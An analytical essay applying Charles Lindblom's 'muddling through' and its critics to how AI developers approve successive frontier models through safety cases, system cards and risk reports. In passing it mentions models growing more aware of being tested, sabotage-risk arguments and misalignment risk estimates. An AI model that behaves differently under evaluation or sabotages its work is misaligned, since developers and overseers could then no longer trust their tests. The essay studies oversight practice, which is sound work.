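# Lindblom's "muddling through" and AI safety approvals: can small steps add up to an unexamined jump in capability?

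## What do AI developers approve, and why might the sum go unexamined?

In 1959, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom used the phrase "muddling through" for making policy by small successive changes, each compared with the current state of affairs. He thought this was better than working out every question from first principles, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a large change, while people can notice and correct the mistakes in a small one.

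The companies that build the most capable AI systems now approve them in a way similar to the one Lindblom described. For each new model, they revise the previous safety document and compare the model with earlier ones. Lindblom wrote about government, and little published work connects his ideas to AI approvals, so the comparison here is an analysis of AI practice in his terms, not something he proposed.

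An AI model is the trained neural network behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do. Developers of frontier models mostly judge their safety under their own rules. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework, though the company says it may also meet some legal requirements.

### Training, internal use and release

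A developer has to decide whether to train a frontier model further, whether to let its own staff and systems use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls these stages research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document.

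Developers decide more than once whether to train a model further. After a first long training run on text, they keep improving the model, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted this kind of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run, 日本時事新聞 reported. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

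Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, is often less cautious than it sounds. A model that OpenAI's employees use for real work can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI regards the move out of the sealed research environment as a large change in risk. Staff use can also reveal new failures that existing pre-deployment tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, and that the company paused access while it built better tests.

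Release opens the model to far more users with more varied purposes, including people trying to make it do harm. At this stage OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

Saying yes to one of these decisions does not commit a developer to saying yes to the next. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was using its strongest model, which it called Model 2, internally and did not plan to release it (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). In an essay on November 30, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of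 advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Senior staff at the developer approve its plans. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans may go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

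### The documents and measures behind a decision

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic (2025) wrote something close to one in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, arguing that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage because it was unreliable at long tasks, bad at hiding its actions, and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as an aspiration for AI, arguing that each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the same rigor hard to achieve.

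A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, gives test results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and several other hazards.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* assessing the catastrophic risk posed by all its public models and any internal model it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

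A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a stronger safety argument. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk, while a model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to deploy it.

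*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, a rough measure of how far a developer has scaled a model up. Anthropic explains in a footnote that three times the computation, combined with algorithms three times as efficient, makes a ninefold effective scale-up. Successive scale-ups also multiply. If effective compute grows ninefold each year, it grows 81-fold in two years, not 18-fold, so "sum" is a slightly misleading word for the combined effect of several scaling steps. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a ninefold increase does not make the model nine times as good at any particular task.

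### Revising a safety case

For a new model, developers usually keep most of the previous safety argument and change the parts that the model affects. Anthropic worked through an example in its pilot report, which it finished after releasing Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4. The company listed thirteen claims on which the argument for Opus 4 depended, along with circumstances that would cast doubt on each, and then checked whether each claim still held for Opus 4.1.

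For six of the thirteen claims, Anthropic's entire answer was "This does not change with the release of Opus 4.1." These included claims about the company's security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and about whether any major government relied heavily on Claude. Other claims needed new evidence. Anthropic reran a lighter version of its alignment audit, a set of tests for bad intentions and bad behavior, and found no major new cause for concern. On the claim that progress was gradual, it described Opus 4.1 as a moderate improvement and redacted some of the details.

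This is reasonable, because a new model does not change the locks on the building, and a team that reargued their adequacy every time would have less time to examine the model. Anthropic found that the old argument needed at least minor revisions to cover two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because both were more aware of being tested and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. The exercise was a rehearsal, since Anthropic's policy did not require such an argument for Opus 4.

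Still, part of the argument carries over from one model to the next. The case for Opus 4.1 depended on its similarity to Opus 4. The case for Opus 4 had rested partly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which people had used very widely with no sign of a serious attempt at sabotage, and which differed only moderately from Opus 4. This is a *continuity argument*, which infers that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models have a good record. Anthropic offered it as partial reassurance alongside direct tests, and one of the supporting claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) still rests on experience with prior models. The same report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

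### The worry, and the three claims inside it

A homeowner might apply to the town council every year, first to add a porch, then to put walls around it, then to build a room on top. Each year the council compares the plan with the house as it now stands, finds the addition modest and approves it. After fifteen years the house could be a hotel, even though no one ever applied to build one.

AI approvals raise the same worry. Each approval covers a small difference between a new model and a recent one, but perhaps nobody ever asked a reviewer to assess the total difference.

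Capability thresholds and Risk Reports concern how dangerous models are now, however they got there. If reviewers can measure the present level of risk well, they may not need to examine how much capability has grown across successive models. But evidence about the present level is often itself a comparison with the last model. Applying an unchanged standard, Anthropic concluded in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model could not stand in for the scarce experts needed to design novel biological or chemical weapons. Part of the evidence was that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had led to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

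How worrying this is depends on which of three claims is at issue: that capability accumulates, that the accumulation goes unexamined, or that a reviewer shown the total would have refused it. Each can be true while the next is false. Capability may have grown enormously while reviewers assessed the total every year. Or reviewers may never have assessed the total, but would have approved it if they had.

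The easiest of these claims to support is that capability accumulates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. Small differences between successive models can also point in the same direction. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded the cybersecurity performance of Mythos 5, and then that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. But some steps are mixed. In a description that *making sense of the misalignment risk model* reproduces, Anthropic said Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable", so adding up small differences requires attention to their direction.

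Whether the accumulated change goes unexamined depends on whether reviewers compared the current model with a distant predecessor, or with a standard that had not moved, and judged the gap. The evidence for that is mostly in the documents. Some reviews clearly look well beyond the latest addition. A Risk Report covers many models at once, and outsiders have checked one in depth. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. But a review of present risk need not assess how far the models have come.

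The hardest claim to show is that a reviewer would have refused, because nobody made that decision and no document records it. A large total is not enough to establish the claim, since a reviewer can conclude that models have advanced further than the developer believed and still not object. In its review, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

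Whether a reviewer would approve the whole jump in capability also depends on the safeguards available and what the reviewer knows. Someone in early 2025, shown the models of late 2026 and asked to approve them with the safeguards of early 2025, might well have said no. The same person could have answered differently if offered the safeguards of late 2026. A reviewer looking back would also know how each intermediate model behaved once people used it. Someone asked to approve the whole jump beforehand wouldn't know this, and might refuse for that reason.

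Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is perhaps the closest to direct evidence, because its chief executive looked at the overall course of development and held models back. But in the September essay, Amodei had asked for a slower pace so that work on the risks could catch up. Someone who objects to the speed of a series of steps may still approve the result if it comes more slowly.

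## Why did Lindblom defend small steps?

Lindblom thought that on most large policy questions, officials cannot learn or keep in mind everything that matters, and they do not agree about what they want. A slower pace, such as Amodei asked for, would do little to solve these problems. Lindblom defended small steps as a way for officials to choose sensibly despite them.

### Root and branch

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, began with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could start by listing every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, in order of importance. He would then rate all the possible outcomes, which means finding out what members of society value and how much of one value they would trade for another. Next he would list every possible policy, from abolishing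 prices and markets to removing all public controls, and use economic theory to compare them. Finally he would choose the policy that secured the most value.

Or he could aim to keep prices level, allowing for full employment and perhaps a few other goals, and ignore everything else. He would compare the few policies that occurred to him, most of them familiar from old controversies. He would predict their results from what similar small steps had done in the past, and he would expect to face the same problem again before long.

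Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method, because the administrator goes back to fundamentals every time, and the modest one the branch method, because the administrator builds out from the present situation in small steps. He argued that people can describe the root method but can't practice it on a complex problem, so officials who claim to use it end up using the branch method without admitting it.

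Two years later, Lindblom (1961) used the American federal budget as an example in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more, and he doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons a full review would need. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together. He thought a more ambitious review might lead to worse decisions by overloading people further.

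### Choosing values and policies together

Under the root method, people decide what they want and then look for the means. Lindblom thought they often find out what they want only by choosing between actual policies. Suppose policies X and Y would provide the same amounts of five values, but X would provide a little more of a sixth value, *f*, and Y a little more of a seventh, *g*. The administrator only has to decide whether he prefers the extra *f* or the extra *g*. He doesn't need a general ranking of the two, and he may choose differently next year if he already has plenty of *f* by then.

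Lindblom compared this to buying a car. The buyer chooses a car and a mix of speed, comfort and status in a single decision, and might struggle to describe his preferences except by pointing to the car he bought. Some of his values, such as an interest in how the car looks, may not have come up until he started shopping.

Means and ends are also hard to separate because some people want as an end what others see only as a means. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* gives the example of traffic congestion. Highways and mass transit are rival solutions, but each also has many supporters who want it for its own sake.

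If people can't agree on a goal, they can't judge a policy by how well it serves that goal. Lindblom's test of a good policy was whether people agreed on the policy itself. In his example, liberals in Congress supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger federal welfare program, while conservatives supported it because it would weaken union demands for private pensions. They would not have reached agreement by first debating the purpose of pensions.

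This test is less useful for AI approvals. Nearly everyone involved wants to avoid a catastrophe, and they mostly disagree about facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If all the reviewers are wrong about that, their agreement doesn't make the model safe. Lindblom left room for this point in a footnote, where he suggested that when people define their objectives by the choice they make, how rational a decision is depends mainly on how accurately they predict its outcome.

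### What the analyst leaves out

The branch method saves work in two ways. The analyst considers only policies that differ slightly from the present one, and then studies only the differences. Two highway budgets 5 percent apart share nearly all their effects, and the analyst can ignore the shared ones.

Anthropic used the same shortcut when it carried parts of its Opus 4 safety argument over to Opus 4.1. The shortcut is a problem for anyone worried about accumulation, because the current options all share the results of earlier steps, and comparing only their differences leaves those results out.

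Lindblom even defended leaving out consequences that everyone would call important. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of the 1959 article, lists three kinds of omission in the branch method: possible outcomes, alternative policies and affected values. He excused officials who neglect a value on the grounds that someone else would probably look after it.

He illustrated this with an imaginary highway program. The president and some advisers agree to spend far more on roads to improve defense, aid economic development and reduce congestion. They ignore road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the destruction of homes and the effect on churchgoing. When the plan reaches Congress, if not before, state representatives and toll-road authorities defend some of the neglected values. Other groups press the officials who carry out the program. Years later, churchmen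 notice that too many people are driving on Sundays and look for a remedy, perhaps without ever connecting the problem with the roads.

Lindblom called this process *partisan mutual adjustment*: many interested parties, with different values and no common plan, respond to one another's decisions. Sometimes a group ignores its effects on others and leaves them to adapt. At other times it avoids policies that would hurt them, or it argues, bargains, makes threats and forms alliances. This coordinates policies much as prices coordinate a market, although no one is responsible for coordinating them. In the 1959 version, as *Assessing incrementalism* recounts it, every important interest has a watchdog, so the system can show "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any single analyst could.

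Lindblom was even willing to leave a total unexamined. He wrote that it might be best to let the size of the military budget emerge from decisions on particular programs and never to raise the total as a separate question. He argued that someone who tries to weigh all defense spending against all welfare spending has nothing definite to think about, and the mind "does not so much calculate as default". He made an exception for total spending and revenue, which the government has to adjust to keep the economy stable.

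In some cases, then, Lindblom recommended leaving the total unexamined, because people judge particular items better than they judge totals. It is not obvious that this is true of AI models. Nobody can test "defense" as a whole, but an evaluator can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds, without knowing how the model differs from its predecessor.

### How a succession of steps corrects mistakes

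Lindblom expected every policy to achieve only part of what its makers hoped and to have effects they didn't want. He favored small steps to keep the resulting mistakes from becoming serious and lasting. Harding University's *Incrementalism and Implementation*, a set of lecture notes, lists his reasons. Earlier steps show what similar steps will probably do. Officials don't have to attempt a big jump, which would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step lets them test their predictions about the last one, and they can adjust quickly because the next decision comes soon.

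Arguing from earlier steps assumes that the new step resembles them, so the argument weakens as the new step becomes less similar. Testing old predictions gives a different and stronger kind of support, because it can reveal a failure nobody expected. But people have to make the predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, and later check them.

Braybrooke and Lindblom developed the branch method more fully in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963) and called the result disjointed incrementalism. The analysis is "disjointed" because many people in different places each work on part of the problem, and no one assembles the parts. It is also remedial, meaning that people try to escape present ills more than to reach an ideal. They return to a problem repeatedly and revise their aims as they go.

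In the book, Braybrooke, a philosopher, and Lindblom also limit where the method should be used. They sort decisions by the size of the change and by how well the decision-makers understand it.

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| High understanding | Some administrative and technical decisions, where comprehensive analysis can work | Revolutionary and utopian decisions, for which no method of analysis exists |
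| Low understanding | Ordinary politics by small steps, where disjointed incrementalism belongs | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities, for which nobody has a well-understood method |

Lindblom and David Braybrooke proposed disjointed incrementalism only for small changes that people understand poorly. They counted a change as small if it affected something relatively unimportant or affected something important only slightly, so whether a change is small depends on what people care about as well as on measurement.

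The grid classifies only one decision at a time, which matters for AI approvals. Every decision in a long series can belong in the lower left-hand box while the total change belongs on the right. This may do no harm if people learn enough along the way to understand the later steps much better than they could have at the start. If they learn little, they have made a large change that they don't understand, and according to Braybrooke and Lindblom, no good method exists for making one.

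### Accumulation as a merit

By 1979, other writers were using "incrementalism" to mean several different things. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, a reply to two decades of criticism, Lindblom separated three kinds of incremental analysis. *Simple incremental analysis* considers only options that differ slightly from the status quo. *Disjointed incrementalism* combines this with the other simplifications just described, including trial and error and the division of analysis among many participants. *Strategic analysis*, the broadest of the three, is the use of any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyze completely. Lindblom thought people should aim for strategic analysis and choose their shortcuts deliberately, since they would fall short of a complete analysis anyway.

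All of these are ways of thinking about a decision. Lindblom distinguished them from *incremental politics*, which means changing policy by small steps, whatever analysis lies behind them. A legislature can take a small step after a sweeping inquiry or after none. Partisan mutual adjustment is also separate, because many parties can check one another over large changes as well as small ones. An AI developer could likewise release models at short intervals, each slightly better than the last, and still assess every one from scratch instead of only comparing it with the one before.

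Critics had complained that small steps could never bring about big changes. Lindblom replied that a quick series of small changes can alter the status quo drastically, and sooner than rare major reforms can. As a hypothetical example, if a government raised a benefit by 5 percent every three months, the benefit would be about 2.65 times its original size after five years. A government that spent those five years fighting over one major reform and won a 50 percent increase would have changed the benefit much less.

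Lindblom knew that small steps add up and counted this in their favor, so showing that AI approvals add up doesn't refute him. A critic has to show that they add up to something harmful and that the usual means of correcting mistakes failed along the way.

Lindblom argued that small steps can move fast because they don't provoke the bitter opposition that stalls drastic proposals. But this raises a difficulty, because in 1959 he had counted on opposition to protect the values that decision-makers neglect. If a step is too small to provoke opponents, the groups that guard those values may not react to it either, and a long series of such steps could go a long way before anyone with an interest at stake objected.

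### The conditions his defense needs

Lindblom's argument works only in certain circumstances, which he left mostly implicit.

1. The steps are small in their effects. A slight change to a policy, or a modest increase in effective compute, is not a small step in this sense if its consequences are large.
2. Feedback is prompt. People find out what one step did before they have taken many more.
3. Errors are reversible. When people discover a mistake, they can still undo it or repair the damage at a cost they can bear.
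4. Each neglected interest has a watchdog, meaning someone who will notice the harm and has enough influence to make the decision-makers respond.

Prompt feedback matters because slow feedback can turn small steps into a large one. If officials change a policy every three months but need eighteen months to see the effects of a change, they will have taken about six steps before they can judge the first. They are then in much the same position as if they had made all six changes at once. Making the steps smaller doesn't necessarily help, because smaller changes have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from the effects of other events. We would need evidence about how AI developers test and monitor models to know whether they get feedback in time.

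Some delay in responding to a harm can be acceptable if the harm is reversible. In the highway example, Lindblom accepted that people might not act to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger had become clear. That is tolerable if the value is Sunday churchgoing, which can recover. But for families whose homes the government demolished for the road, even a vigorous watchdog would by then be too late to save them.

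The economist Abram Bergson questioned the reliance on watchdogs in a comment published with the 1961 paper. He wondered whether an official who neglected something important, trusting others to weigh it, "might not often be disappointed". Lindblom later narrowed the claim. In his 1979 article, he argued that mutual adjustment works on ordinary policy questions but is weak or absent on the grand ones, such as the distribution of wealth and power, because people rarely challenge the basic arrangements they grew up with.

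This condition is harder to meet for AI approvals, because a watchdog has to know about a decision to object to it. A toll-road authority can read a highway bill, but people outside an AI company may not know that its staff have started using a new model, and the company decides how much to tell them.

### Bendor's test of the argument

Lindblom made his argument in words, which makes it hard to tell exactly which assumptions it needs. In *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995), Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford University, built a mathematical model to find out which of Lindblom's claims follow, and when. He tested three claims: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision-makers working on it, and to search only among options close to the status quo, which he called local search.

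Repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers do bring the benefits Lindblom expected if different areas of policy don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, even these claims fail. For example, a transport department and a housing department might each keep improving their own policies while undoing each other's gains, and neither would make progress by trying again.

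Local search, Lindblom's best-known recommendation, fared worst in Bendor's analysis. Bendor found that in many plausible settings it lacks the advantage Lindblom claimed for it. A walker in thick fog who only steps uphill may end up on a hillock and miss a mountain just across the valley. Lindblom had acknowledged this risk in 1959, when he wrote that officials might overlook excellent policies that their small steps never led them to consider.

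Unlike the walker, who risks stopping too low, AI developers may climb too high, or at least higher than anyone has checked. Bendor's result still matters here because it removes any general presumption that small steps lead to good outcomes. Developers who justify a step by its small size have to show that their own circumstances favor small steps.

Twenty years later, Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's criticism of the root method, the comprehensive approach he rejected, had held up well. There was stronger evidence that individuals are limited in what they can work out and that conflicting preferences affect policy. Disjointed incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its parts were thriving in fields such as computer science, where people often combine them with techniques from the root method.

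Bendor recommends mixing methods. In an interview for *Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015), he described planning a route from A to G, looking around at G, and only then planning how to get to R. He meant this as good advice for a hard problem, and it often is, but it also means that nobody decides at A whether to go to R.

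## What did Lindblom's critics object, and how were they answered?

Lindblom's first critics mostly feared that small steps would change too little. Only some of the objections concern steps that add up to something unwanted, which is the worry about AI approvals.

### Too little change

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, argued in *Muddling Through: Science or Inertia?* (1964) that Lindblom's method suits only fairly stable conditions. In his view, present policies must be good enough that slight improvements will do, and both the problems and the means of dealing with them must stay much the same over time.

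If a town's water is poisoning people, making it 5 percent less poisonous achieves little, and the town might do better to gamble on a new supply. Officials facing a new problem have no existing policy to adjust. When the means of solving a problem have changed, experience with the old ones can mislead, as it does generals who prepare for the last war. Dror also worried that officials who preferred to do nothing would use Lindblom's article as an excuse.

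Lindblom replied in 1979 that frequent small steps can bring about change faster than rare large ones. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* defends him similarly, arguing that critics often confused his view with conservatism. Favoring marginal changes does not commit someone to a particular pace or direction.

Weiss and Woodhouse took up the defense again in 1992. They listed four lasting complaints about incrementalism: that it has no goals, is conservative, works for only a few kinds of problem, and is hostile to analysis. They doubted all four, but they also thought scholars had neglected the more useful question of how people who work by small steps could get better at it.

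Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, agrees that incrementalism is neither inherently conservative nor likely to cause drift. He blames slow policy change on the pull of the status quo, which often keeps officials from taking any step. In one theory he describes, policy is harder to change when there are more "veto players", the people or bodies whose consent a change needs, and when their views are further apart. Lindblom made a similar complaint about American government in 1979, and included business interests among those able to block change.

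These replies mostly answer the charge that the method is slow, but they make the opposite worry more pressing. If the method does not set the pace or direction of the steps, people can follow it while moving quickly in one direction for years.

Dror's conditions about continuity also still hold after the replies. He was thinking mainly of outside changes, such as new knowledge, but a series of small steps can gradually produce the same break in continuity. If each step leaves a problem 95 percent like the one before, experience from the last step is a fair guide to the next decision. But if the differences compound, the problem after twenty steps is only about 36 percent like the original, and people who still rely on what they learned at the start may be badly wrong.

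Paul Schulman objected in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) that some undertakings do not divide into small steps. His main example was the American Moon landing program. Spending a tenth of the money would not have put anyone on the Moon. Schulman argued that such programs have to reach a certain size before they produce much of anything, and that they are unstable and tend either to grow or to decay.

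A defender of Lindblom could point out that NASA's engineers proceeded by steps, one test flight after another, but the president and Congress had committed the country to the destination before most of those flights. Schulman's objection therefore concerns decisions too large to split up and has little to do with small steps adding up. The large decision in his example was at least visible, and people could argue about it.

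### Steps without a direction

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, agreed with Lindblom that nobody can carry out the root method. But he objected in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that nothing in Lindblom's method guides how small steps add up to a large change. The steps might lead in a circle, or scatter in several directions without making progress. He also thought that bargaining among interested groups would favor the powerful, since people with little power have few representatives in the bargaining.

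Etzioni disputed Lindblom's description of government too. American defense spending rose from about 5 percent of national output in 1950 to about 10 percent in 1951, after the Korean War began, and it stayed near the higher level for the rest of the decade. The small yearly adjustments in later budgets all started from a level that the decision to fight had set. Someone who studied only those budgets might miss this and conclude that Congress made defense policy incrementally. Etzioni thought this pattern was common, and that many small decisions either work out the details of a fundamental decision or prepare for one.

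His alternative, mixed scanning, combines two levels of review. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras. One covers the whole sky without much detail, and the other examines areas where the first has shown something interesting. Decision-makers would occasionally survey their main options in outline and choose a direction, then take small steps until the next survey. They would also need rules for dividing their effort between the two levels, and for changing the division when circumstances change.

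Lindblom disagreed with this less than one might expect. By 1979 he was recommending that people choose their analytical shortcuts deliberately, and an occasional broad review could be one of them. *Assessing incrementalism* observes that if incrementalism is always a hybrid of this kind, it differs little from its supposed rival.

Atkinson is right that small steps do not imply drift, because someone with a settled aim can pursue it gradually. But Lindblom wanted people to revise their aims as they learned what each policy was like, and if every revision is small, the aims can drift along with the policies. Etzioni's periodic review would help only if the reviewers looked at how far both the aims and the policies had moved.

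Lindblom also granted much of the objection. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes a 1979 passage in which he wrote that important changes often come about indirectly and surprise many participants: "Incremental changes add up; often more happens than meets the eye." He meant this to encourage reformers, who could sometimes smuggle in changes that opponents would have blocked. But participants who are surprised by a change probably did not review it as a whole. Lindblom and his critics therefore agreed that small changes can add up unexamined, but disagreed about how much this mattered.

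### Effects that come late or all at once

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner attacked the claim that people learn from small steps. In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), they argued that small trials mislead people when a policy's effects are delayed or appear only after it passes some threshold. People need a theory of how the policy works to tell whether a good result means it is safe or only that its effects have not arrived. Lindblom had hoped that small steps would let people manage with much less theory.

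In a hypothetical lake, the fish can survive up to 100 tons of a pollutant that never breaks down, and a factory adds 5 tons a year. For twenty years, inspectors find healthy fish and approve the next 5 tons. In the twenty-first year, the fish die. The twenty good results showed that the fish could survive 100 tons, but were no evidence that they could survive 105.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes a similar problem with arsenic. American farmers began using inorganic insecticides in the 1860s and soon saw better harvests. A few early tests suggested that the chemicals might damage the soil, but more reassuring tests got more publicity. In 1891 the magazine *Garden and Forest* warned that so much poison in so many hands must be a danger "in the aggregate". By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural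 level, and growers had trouble keeping newly planted trees alive. The arsenic had built up over many sprayings, and each good harvest had encouraged farmers to spray again.

Ian Lustick, another political scientist, generalized from such cases to explain when Lindblom's method works. In Atkinson's summary of Lustick's 1980 article, the method does well when the important variables change continuously, without thresholds or sharp breaks. It does worse when a decision cannot be broken into manageable pieces, as with a large weapons purchase, or when the budget leaves no room for trial and error. *Assessing incrementalism* cites Lustick for the point that incrementalism is less likely where one set of actors has disproportionate control.

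This is the strongest objection to accumulation as such, because it explains how steps that all looked harmless can produce a serious harm. It also weakens Lindblom's assurance that people can correct mistakes as they go. In a 1965 book he gave the example of a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with a series of one-way streets, and who can presumably change one back if it makes matters worse. *Assessing incrementalism* replies that decisions create institutions and attract supporters, so reversing them, even one at a time, gets harder as they accumulate. For example, a shopkeeper who has moved to suit the new traffic pattern will object if the city restores the old one.

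The same article notes that Lindblom never carefully separated reversing a decision from remedying its effects. Farmers could stop spraying arsenic at any time, but it stayed in the ground and decades later was still causing rice plants in parts of the Mississippi Valley to abort.

In his defense, Lindblom never said that his methods suited every problem. Atkinson quotes his 1965 remark about mutual adjustment that "a general endorsement of it seems as misplaced as a general condemnation". Larger steps would not have saved the lake either. If the factory had added 50 tons a year, the fish would have died in the third year, and the inspectors would have had less time to study them. So the lake example is a stronger objection to treating a good record as proof of safety than to taking small steps. The inspectors needed to measure the pollutant and test in a laboratory how much of it a fish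 can tolerate.

### A choice that nobody was offered

The economist Alfred Kahn's *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) was about markets, not Lindblom. His best-known example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was the only way to reach Ithaca that worked in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to commuters' dismay.

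Each traveler decided only how to make a particular trip, and on a fine day it made sense to take the bus. The railway had to make one large decision, whether to run trains at all, and its main evidence was ticket sales. Many people may have valued being able to take the train in a snowstorm, but they had no way to pay for that option when there was no snow.

As an invented example, suppose the line loses $20,000 a year, and 1,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to keep it available for bad weather. Together they would pay $30,000, more than the loss, so the line would be worth keeping. But nobody asks them for the $30, and the railway closes the line because fares alone don't cover its costs.

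If each resident would pay only $10 to keep the line open, the total is $10,000, and closing it is the right decision, at least for these people. But nobody has asked them, and they may be just as upset on the day of the last train. Kahn argued that when a hundred small choices bring about a large result, the same people wouldn't necessarily have voted for it. It's also possible that they would have.

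For this reason I would not put too much weight on the commuters' dismay, if

 the question is whether closing the line was a mistake. People often regret losing things they would not have paid to keep. Futility Closet calls the closure an outcome that no one preferred, but to establish that, someone would have had to find out what the travelers would have paid.

Kahn's argument is nonetheless the closest classical statement of the worry that small choices can add up to an outcome nobody chose. It is especially awkward for Lindblom, because he took the market as a model of how people can coordinate without a coordinator. Prices coordinate only what people can buy and sell, and the continued availability of a reliable winter train was not for sale. The threshold problem appears here too, since each lost fare made almost no difference to the service until enough had been lost to end it.

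The obvious remedy is to ask the large question while people can still act on the answer, perhaps by proposing a subsidy or selling annual subscriptions. Ithaca's travelers were scattered and could not easily do this. An AI developer makes every decision in its own series of approvals, so it could consider their combined effect whenever it chose.

### Trial and error with dangerous technology

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they dedicated *Averting Catastrophe* to him. They accepted that people cannot foresee every error in a complex technology and have to learn from mistakes. But they thought ordinary trial and error works well only if the errors are mild enough to bear and understandable feedback arrives fairly quickly. Many budgets meet both conditions, but dangerous technologies may not meet either. Persuasive evidence of the harm done by the pesticide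 DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years to accumulate.

They studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the greenhouse effect and threats to the ozone layer. They drew a modified form of trial and error from these cases. Regulators first take precautions against the worst that might happen. They then reduce their uncertainty by testing the most important risks and monitoring experience, rather than just waiting for accidents. As they learn more, they tighten or relax the original precautions.

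Morone and Woodhouse thought the rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Containment included biological measures to make any escaped organism unlikely to establish itself outside the laboratory.

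Researchers then tested worst cases, focusing at first on the bacterium used in most of the experiments. When they found no danger, the agency relaxed some of its rules, and researchers tested the next suspected hazard. Eventually the agency dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

This was a large change made through small approvals, and Morone and Woodhouse thought it was a good one. The arsenic sprayers had also gone forward step by step on good results, but those results were harvests, which were poor evidence about the soil. The genetic researchers tested for the harm people feared, so each relaxation of the rules had some evidence of its own besides the last relaxation having gone well.

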